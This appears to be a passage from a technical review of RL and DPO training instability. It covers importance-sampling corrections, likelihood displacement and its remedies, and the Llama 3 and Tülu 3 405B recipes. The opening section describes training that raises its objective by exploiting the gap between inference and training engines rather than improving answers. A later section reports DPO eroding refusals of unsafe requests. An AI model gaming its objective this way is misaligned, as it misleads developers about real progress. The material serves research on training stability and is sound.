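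*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* offers a mechanism. If $X_t$ is a token's contribution to the objective and $\mu/\pi$ is the inference engine's probability divided by the training engine's, then sampling from the inference engine adds roughly

$$\sum_t \text{Cov}\!\left(X_t,\ \frac{\mu}{\pi}\right)$$

to the objective. Training can raise this sum without improving any answer, by making the inference engine produce tokens with large positive contributions more often than the training engine's probabilities warrant. The difference between the engines then becomes something that training increases. This would turn rounding errors that mostly cancel into errors that point the same way, which are exactly the ones the first-order approximation handles badly.

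Experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B fit this account. Truncated importance sampling, which corrects the ratios but leaves the engines unchanged, made the mismatch grow much more slowly. It did not stop the growth, so there must be other causes. One may be clipping, since the mismatch grew faster with an upper clip range of 0.2 than with 0.24 or 0.28. By step 400, the strictest setting clipped only 0.35% of tokens and the loosest 0.13%. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that clipping was necessary, because they compared clipping with no clipping at all.

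*Beyond Precision* (2026) also treats the mismatch as a failure of optimisation, and links it to noisy gradients. It proposes lowering the learning rate when the average response length surges, which it reports is a reliable early warning of instability. This kept the mismatch small and gave better peak performance than standard importance sampling with a constant learning rate. The result is compatible with the VeXact runs, because identical engines remove the original difference and smaller updates may keep training from amplifying it.

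### Correcting the ratios

The capped token weight that Ma and colleagues compared with R3 is called *truncated importance sampling* (TIS). Yao and colleagues proposed it in August 2025, and at least five training frameworks adopted it within weeks. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the training engine gives it 0.15, the token was sampled too rarely, and a weight of 1.5 compensates. The cap stops a few tokens with very large weights from dominating the update. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper on the method, reports that TIS stabilises training even when precision is aggressively reduced during generation.

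Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the cap is necessary. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, their upper limit on the noise in the gradient was more than twenty times as high with the exact ratio as with no correction. A few tokens on which the engines disagreed sharply caused almost all of this. In the dense model they measured for comparison, the engines' probabilities differed by about the size of BF16 rounding errors. Extreme differences were much more common in the mixture-of-experts model, and became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

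Yu and colleagues also object to using the same cap for every token. Suppose the odds of a token are three times as high in the training engine as in the inference engine. If the training engine's probability $p$ is 0.1, the ratio is 2.8. If $p$ is 0.99, the same disagreement gives a ratio of only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore cut the weight of the first token and leave the second alone. Their method, *calibrated importance sampling*, limits the ratio of the odds, which gives each token a cap of

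$$1 + \lambda(1-p)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the caps for the two tokens are 1.9 and 1.01. The method had the highest average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models tested. But when the cap for very confident tokens became smaller than the rounding error of the stored probabilities, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

Liu and colleagues correct whole responses instead. Their *masked importance sampling* multiplies the response's update by its full ratio and drops the response if that ratio exceeds a limit. In one variant, the limit applies to the geometric mean of the token ratios, as in GSPO, so that the method doesn't drop long responses merely because of their length.

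DeepSeek adopted a form of sequence masking for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It drops responses with a negative advantage when the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated them, as measured by KL divergence. Because the calculation uses the inference engine's probabilities, it covers both mismatch and staleness. DeepSeek keeps responses with a positive advantage, reasoning that a model learns most from its own mistakes but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The company reports that masking improved stability "in certain training scenarios" that were otherwise unstable.

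Qi, who later led the DPPO work, and colleagues compared these corrections in the same stability test on a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model. They repeated some runs in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
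| GRPO with masking of whole responses | BF16 | 95% | stable, but slow |
| 16-bit floating point in both engines | FP16 | 99% | stable |

On AIME 2024, training with masking in BF16 reached 34%, and training in FP16 reached 39%. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to optimizing the training engine's policy, when users and benchmarks get only the inference engine's. Slow learning may also contribute, because multiplying by the full ratio gives some responses far more weight than others.

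Combining the corrections works better than TIS alone. In the VeXact study's GRPO experiments, the vLLM runs that came closest to VeXact's reward curve capped the weights of individual tokens with TIS and also rejected whole responses with a large accumulated mismatch. For the rejection test, measuring the gap between the engines worked better than measuring how far the policy had moved since generation. The researchers chose the thresholds by following earlier work, and without a zero-mismatch run a developer could hardly tell whether they were right. VeRL now includes options for both weighting and rejection, as described in its *Rollout Correction*.

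### Removing the difference at its source

*FP16*, an older 16-bit format, has ten bits for precision and five for range, compared with BF16's seven and eight. The next number after 1 is therefore 1.00098 instead of 1.0078, and the sum in the earlier example comes to 1.00586 in either order. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller when both engines used FP16.

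With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered in their test. Even the plain policy gradient with the exact ratio worked, although the variance of that ratio normally makes the method impractical. FP16 also made training faster or more stable in a 3B model from another family, Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The 3B model became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16. The benefit appears in both dense and mixture-of-experts models, from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

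More precise generation alone can also stabilize training. When Qi and colleagues trained in BF16 but generated in 32-bit arithmetic, the run was stable, but generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 caused no slowdown, but it has a narrower range than BF16. The largest number it can hold is about 65,500, compared with about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for BF16. Very small gradients also round to zero in FP16 unless the software multiplies the loss by a large factor first and divides the gradients afterwards. Standard frameworks do this automatically, but Qi and colleagues warn that extremely large models may still produce numbers outside the range. FP16 generation is also slower than the 8-bit generation that caused the larger mismatch in Qwen's runs.

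Using identical kernels for training and generation, as VeXact does, removes the mismatch completely, but these kernels must add numbers in a fixed order, which rules out some of the optimisations that make inference engines fast. The VeXact researchers recovered part of the lost speed with standard techniques such as splitting the model's layers across processors. They cite DeepSeek-V4, whose developers wrote faster kernels that give the same result at any batch size, as evidence that the remaining slowdown can be reduced.

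## DPO lowers the probability of preferred answers: the likelihood displacement experiments

DPO generates no text during training, so it cannot have a mismatch between generation and training engines. But in many DPO runs, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss also falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

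### How both probabilities can fall

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\, (g_w - g_l), \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w)\big)$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A drop of 10 for the preferred response and 30 for the rejected one therefore improves the loss as much as a rise of 10 for the preferred response and a drop of 10 for the rejected one, because both widen the gap by 20.

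The gradient does push the preferred response up, but the two responses share the same parameters, so pushing the rejected one down can drag the preferred one with it. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \eta\beta w\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \eta\beta w\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

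The gap grows by $\eta\beta w\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the log-probability of the preferred response falls whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_l$ to be longer than $g_w$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their inner product is 1.5. In units of $\eta\beta w$, the log-probability of the preferred response then falls by 0.5, that of the rejected response falls by 2.5, and the gap widens by 2.

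Preference datasets contain many similar pairs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, give an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, in which "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" is preferred to "Dan got coke out of the cooler". They measured the gradients of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the dataset's test set and found a positive inner product for 71.4% of pairs. Fewer preferred responses than that would actually fall, because the inner product must also exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. (Another of their examples has "Female." as both responses. Such a pair is harmless under DPO, because identical gradients cancel.)

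Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the fall differently. They calculate that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the preferred one's, by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. This factor grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. However, training changes probabilities only through the parameters, and a given change in log-probability alters a rare response's probability proportionally less. The two effects cancel, which is why $g_w$ and $g_l$ have equal weights in the gradient above. The rejected response can still dominate the update, but only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$.

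### A thousand passes over a hundred pairs

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, recorded both log-probabilities while training GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs of assistant answers. The run was extremely long, at 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the average log-probabilities and the weight $w$ of a pair with the average gap. Sasaki and Sato do not report $\beta$ or the gap before training, so the weights are calculated for two assumed values of $\beta$, with the gap at epoch 1 as the starting point.

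| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Weight if $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight if $\beta = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 | 0.014 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 | 0.0000084 | 0.24 |

The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 61.1, which makes a typical preferred answer about $3 \times 10^{26}$ times less likely. If the answer had 100 tokens, each token would be on average 46% less likely than before. The log-probability of rejected answers fell almost three times as far, so the loss kept decreasing.

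By epoch 1,000, a pair with the average gap would have almost no weight in the update if $\beta$ was 0.1, but still about half its original weight if $\beta$ was 0.01. A shrinking weight fits the slowdown in the table, where the preferred log-probability fell by about 0.34 per epoch up to epoch 100 and by only 0.03 per epoch afterwards. As a pair's weight approaches zero, the pair stops affecting the model, but this doesn't restore the preferred answer's probability, and updates on other pairs can continue to lower it.

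Those other pairs are the ones the model has not yet fitted. In a similar run on 1,000 pairs, the 10% of pairs with the most accumulated weight accounted for 11% of the total after one epoch and 44% after 1,000 epochs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a different dataset, this share reached 52% after three epochs, so the weight can become this concentrated in a large model within a normal training run.

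### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They tested it in about the simplest setting possible, where the prompt contained a statement and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. They gave each model a round of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

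| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The largest fall, in the last row, was benign because the model still agreed, but with a different token. The fall from 0.85 to 0.01 was catastrophic because "Yes" gained probability at the expense of "No". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or tokens, or to the fine-tuning before DPO. None of these is necessary, since the experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results without the initial fine-tuning. The severity shows no clear trend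 with model size, although three models from different families are too few to rule one out.

A language model stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ and scores the token by multiplying this vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. Razin and colleagues show that a DPO step raises a token's log-probability in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$, plus a term that is the same for every token. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, one for how well the token works as a short answer and one for how positive it is. "Yes" is (1, 1), "No" is (1, −1) and "Never" is (1, −2). If the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", then $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ is (0, 1), which is the positive direction. The products are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", so the training favours "Yes" most, because "No" differs from "Never" only in being less negative.

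### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. With $h_w$ as the sum of the model's internal representations over the preferred response, and $h_l$ as the same sum over the rejected one, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = h_w \cdot h_l - \|h_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with representations in place of gradients. The derivation treats the representations as if training could change them directly and sets some coefficients to 1, so the score needed an experimental test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring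 groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between representations were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. The score therefore depends on length as well as similarity in meaning, and Razin and colleagues corrected for length when they used it to filter data.

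The most serious displacement occurred in models trained to refuse harmful requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as preferred. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. These rates are for the training prompts, but refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The DPO training included no helpfulness data that could explain the drop.

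When both answers in a pair are refusals, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of refusing in general. Consistent with this, training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. Pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect.

The refusal experiment also shows that the common advice to train on a model's own answers does not always work. Yan and colleagues tested this advice on mathematics with Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters. Before training, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the 13B model's answers. This share rose to 37.1% after DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, but fell to 26.8% when both answers came from elsewhere. For the 33B model, the share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own answers and to 46.6% with outside ones. Outside answers therefore lowered the score of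 only the smaller model, though this is a single comparison between two sizes. To build pairs from a model's own answers, Yan and colleagues matched the best of eight with the worst and removed prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Razin and colleagues also used the models' own answers in the refusal experiment, but the two answers in most of their pairs differed very little.

### SquaredPO

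Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. With $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the KL divergence is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t)$ over all responses, where $f(t) = t \log t$. This sum is smallest when the trained and reference policies are identical. But the DPO loss contains only responses from the dataset, and Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only those responses leads to the same loss. By itself, $f(t)$ is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Under this narrower penalty, the best policy therefore cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

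Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$. The implicit reward in the loss becomes

$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

SquaredPO is DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as the response becomes less likely. If $\beta = 0.01$ and a response has fallen to 1/55 of its reference probability, its implicit reward is about −0.04 under DPO and −2.2 under SquaredPO. A preferred response that falls this far therefore raises the SquaredPO loss sharply.

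Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using LoRA and $\beta = 0.01$. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. The persistent fall under DPO was much less common with the smaller model, but the dataset also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

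Summary quality followed the same pattern. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model.

The comparison may also favor SquaredPO, because the same $\beta$ constrains the two methods very differently. For DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ to assign 90% probability to one response being better, the gap in log-probability has to widen by 220. For SquaredPO, the rejected response's log-probability has to fall by only about 4 if the preferred one's stays the same. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gap for DPO would have to widen by only 4.4, so DPO might have been stable too, but Pipano and colleagues used 0.01 for every method.

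### Raising the preferred response or restraining the rejected one

The most direct remedy is to add a term that rewards the likelihood of the preferred response, as Meta did for Llama 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows why the weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose. The total push on the preferred response is $\beta w + \alpha$. With the common values $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added term is 20 times as strong as DPO's own push at the start of training, when $w$ is 0.5. As the model fits the pair, $w$ approaches zero and only the added term remains, so training becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In an example with two responses, $\alpha$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the policy far from the reference.

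A variant called DPOP penalises the preferred response only when it falls below its reference probability. The penalty sits inside the sigmoid, next to the two implicit rewards, so a large enough fall in the rejected response can still outweigh it. Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. Their Bounded-DPO replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ in the loss with

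$$\lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this mixture never falls below half the reference probability, even if the policy's probability of the rejected response drops to zero. Once it reaches zero, the loss can fall further only if the preferred response becomes more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that, at this $\lambda$, the preferred response keeps at least half its reference probability if the loss falls at every step. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair, so it does not rule out a larger drop caused by updates on other pairs.

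DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ below 1. In the earlier example, with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, a factor of 0.6 makes the preferred response rise by 0.1 instead of falling by 0.5, but the gap between the two responses widens by 1 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally when the gradients are similar, and they recommend a factor close to 1 to preserve most of the gap. In the example, however, the preferred response would still fall by 0.43 with a factor of 0.95, so a factor that close to 1 may not be enough for the most similar pairs.

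Yan and colleagues reduce the rejected response's influence by giving it a separate $\beta$. When they trained a model to write poems with $\beta = 0.1$ for the preferred response, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ below 0.08 did not consistently improve the results.

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged and removes the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than DPO on the full dataset with an added likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Filtering therefore worked better here, but it required discarding at least 85% of the data. A developer with more varied pairs might need to discard far fewer.

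### Higher likelihood does not reliably bring more wins

All these remedies are based on the assumption that preferred responses should stay likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using a 7B model and Cohere's 35B Command R. They trained each model with DPO and with two related losses, trying six values of the main setting for each loss. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

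Neither a higher likelihood of the preferred responses nor a wider gap reliably produced more wins. Intermediate values usually gave the best results. A curve with a single bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with about 24% less error for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. The similar improvement at both sizes suggests that the peak is real, although such a curve always fits at least as well as a straight line. With DPO, very wide gaps coincided with a decline in win probability after about 1,000 steps.

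Shi and colleagues think a slightly lower likelihood helps by making the answers more varied, but too low a likelihood lets in irrelevant tokens. The best likelihood also depends on the task. On two sets of trivia questions, which test factual recall, models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better.

These results are compatible with the lost refusals. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability can easily shift from the preferred answer to another good one, but a harmful request leaves few options besides refusing and complying. The average likelihood of preferred responses cannot distinguish the two cases, so a developer also has to look at what the model writes.

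The study also tested the likelihood term with three values of $\beta$ and four weights. The term barely affected performance in settings where it barely changed the likelihood, and in other settings it could raise the likelihood too far. Tuning the weight is therefore better than assuming that a larger one is safer.

Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring the entropy of the ten most likely tokens. In DPO runs, this entropy rose at first, as the preferred tokens lost some of their probability advantage, and later began to fall as other tokens became dominant. The fall often began when win probability peaked. A developer can compute the entropy without human ratings, but the win probabilities came from a reward model, which can have the same biases as the policy.

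### Sensitivity to β and the learning rate

A pair's weight in DPO falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the gap has grown by $2.2/\beta$, so pairs keep their influence for much longer when $\beta$ is small. This may be why the probability of the preferred responses kept falling in the Llama runs with $\beta = 0.01$. It also fits the summarisation runs of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, where models with a loose constraint peaked early and then declined.

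The learning rate controls how quickly the policy covers that distance. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further without making the early steps much smaller, even though $\beta$ multiplies the gradient. The Adam family of optimisers, which both Shi and colleagues and Pipano and colleagues used, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor largely cancels out.

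There is little experimental evidence on how the learning rate affects displacement. Shi and colleagues used peak rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$ but did not compare their effects. Pipano and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, at least ten times lower, and DPO still severely displaced the preferred responses over four epochs. A low learning rate alone evidently does not prevent displacement if training continues long enough with a small $\beta$.

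## Repeated rounds of preference training: Llama 3 405B and Tülu 3 405B

A DPO dataset usually contains responses from earlier models, and reward models learn from similar data. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones in this data. Many developers therefore train in rounds. They sample new responses from the latest model, have people or a judge model compare them, and train again. Researchers call this *iterative DPO*, or *iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) when each round trains a reward model and then optimises the policy against it.

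### How an error passes from one round to the next

The previous round's model generates the new responses. If that model overuses lists, many new pairs will have lists in both responses, and annotators will have few chances to reject them. Labels can also carry an error into the next round, for example when a reward model that favours lists selects the training examples. Developers often use the previous round's model as the new reference policy too, so the DPO loss measures movement from a model that already overuses lists. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that such errors can grow from round to round, and that over-optimisation in iterative DPO therefore depends on the stability of the reference as well as on $\beta$.

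The solution of the KL-constrained problem shows how fast this can happen. The best policy in one round is the reference multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the rewards add up. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a paper on staged DPO for models that process images and text, derives the result after $N$ rounds:

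$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward includes an undeserved bonus of 0.05 for lists in every round. After one round, the odds that the model produces a list rather than an equally good answer without one are 1.65 times the original odds. After six rounds, they are about 20 times the original odds. If every round used the original reference instead, the factor would stay at 1.65. Errors that change from round to round partly cancel, so a small persistent bias can do more harm than a larger random error. Useful rewards add up in the same way, which is why the paper treats the accumulation as an advantage.

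Repeated rounds of preference training can fail to converge even when the labels contain no mistakes. A group of annotators may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each person's ranking is consistent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that with such preferences, iterative DPO can oscillate indefinitely around a balanced mix of answers if the reference policy and the samples depend on the current policy in certain ways.

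Repeated training does not always strengthen an existing trait, though. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with repeated cycles of DPO and measured traits such as misanthropy. The two traits tested did not grow stronger when each cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference.

### Llama 3 405B: six rounds of DPO

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture-of-experts model to maximise training stability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pretraining.

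In each round, annotators compared pairs of responses, each pair from two different models. They rated how much better the preferred response was and sometimes edited it to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far. For each prompt, Meta then sampled 10 to 30 responses, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. It fine-tuned a pretrained checkpoint on these responses and other examples, then trained the resulting model with DPO.

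For DPO, Meta mainly used the latest batches of preference data, because they came from models closest to the one it was training. Older comparisons remain useful for the reward model, which has to judge many kinds of response. For both DPO and the reward model, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators had rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other.

According to the Llama 3 paper, every round fine-tuned a pretrained checkpoint rather than continuing from the previous round's parameters. If so, an earlier round could affect a later one only through the samples and labels. Some errors did enter through this data. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks and an overly apologetic tone. It removed or modified such examples with simple rules, and limited the use of phrases such as "I'm sorry".

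A similar problem occurred with code. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when Meta trained them on data from a larger, better model, but training the 405B model on its own output did not help and could even make it worse. The most likely reason is that there was no stronger model to generate its data, so its own mistakes went back into training. Meta solved this by running the generated programs to get feedback that did not depend on the model, and used this method to produce about a million coding dialogues.

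### Formatting tokens and the likelihood term

Meta used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO, and made two changes to the loss. The first was to leave out the special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends, in both the chosen and rejected responses. When these tokens counted in the loss, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

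Meta hypothesizes that this happens because both responses contain the same tokens, so DPO trains the model to make them more and less likely at once. The two effects don't cancel because the text before the tokens differs. DPO makes stopping more likely after the preferred text and less likely after the rejected text. The model will stop too early if it overgeneralizes the first change and continue too long if it overgeneralizes the second, which is consistent with both failures.

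The second change added a term for the likelihood of the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the format of answers and counter likelihood displacement. The paper does not specify whether this term uses the response's total log-probability or the average per token, so a developer who copied the weight could get a very different result. At the start of training, DPO's own gradient on the preferred response's log-probability has a weight of 0.05. The added term is four times as strong as this if it uses the total, but about 70 times weaker if it uses the per-token average for a response of 284 tokens, the average length in Meta's preference data.

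Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions such as how many paragraphs to write. In the paper's introduction, Meta writes that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. But the paper includes no PPO settings or training curves, so it is better evidence about how much compute PPO needed than about whether PPO becomes unstable at 405 billion parameters.

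### Tülu 3: the same base model with other settings

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the same pretrained Llama 3.1 models on its own data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, one stage of DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ai2 went through these stages once rather than in repeated rounds, but it published far more about its settings than Meta did.

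Tülu 3 uses *length-normalised* DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens $|y|$:

$$\hat{r}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Small changes over many tokens can no longer add up to a large implicit reward for a long response. The chosen $\beta$ of 5 is higher than Meta's 0.1, but it acts like an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.02 for a response of 250 tokens and 0.1 for one of 50 tokens.

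Lambert and colleagues chose this loss after testing several methods on an early checkpoint, which had an average benchmark score of 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the score to 55.2, and PPO reached at most 55.5. Length-normalised DPO reached 57.3 with $\beta = 5$ and one pass through the data. With three passes, it scored 53.4 at the same $\beta$ and learning rate, and 46.8 with $\beta = 2$. The amount of training and the strength of the constraint, set by $\beta$, mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The comparison also favours length-normalised DPO, because the team tried six settings for it and only one, with three passes, for ordinary DPO.

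The table gives the learning rates for each model size and the accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, after each stage.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| DPO batch size | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| PPO learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| MATH after supervised fine-tuning | 31.5% | 53.7% | 63.4% |
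| MATH after DPO | 42.0% | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| MATH after reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 63.0% | 67.3% |

The lower learning rates for larger models come more from common practice than from measurement. With one set of preference data, the 70B model scored 72.7 at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and 71.2 at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. With the final data, it scored 71.1 at the higher rate and 74.4 at the lower one, so the best rate depended on the data as well as the model's size.

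Meta's DPO learning rate was 50 times as high as Ai2's for the same 405B base model, and both teams released a working model. This shows that model size alone does not determine a safe learning rate. The teams used different losses and data, so neither could necessarily have used the other's rate.

DPO lowered the MATH score only at 405B. We can't tell whether size was the reason, because this was a single run with its own preference data. The loss was also temporary. Lambert and colleagues report that 25 steps of reinforcement learning raised the MATH score by more than 5 points.

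### PPO at 405 billion parameters

For the reinforcement learning stage, Ai2 used PPO and saved compute by using a value model with 8 billion parameters, about 1/51 the size of the policy. OpenAI had made a similar choice for InstructGPT. Ai2 initialised its value models from a reward model, which had worked better in its tests than initialising them from the DPO model. ByteDance later found that this kind of initialisation was harmful for long reasoning, but the Tülu 3 405B run limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

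Developers could do little tuning at this size. Each step took about 35 minutes, most of it for the update rather than for generating responses. The final run took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or almost 11,800 GPU-hours, compared with 520 for the 8B model. In its smaller development runs, Ai2 had tested at least four KL coefficients per task. Testing four coefficients for one task at 405B would have occupied all 256 GPUs for more than a week.

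Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) says the team instead followed the principle of using lower learning rates for larger models. The team did narrow the training data to MATH problems after some initial runs. Limited compute ended the final run after 75 steps, while accuracy on MATH was still rising. The run shows that PPO can improve a 405B model with cautious settings, but it was too short to show whether training would have stayed stable.

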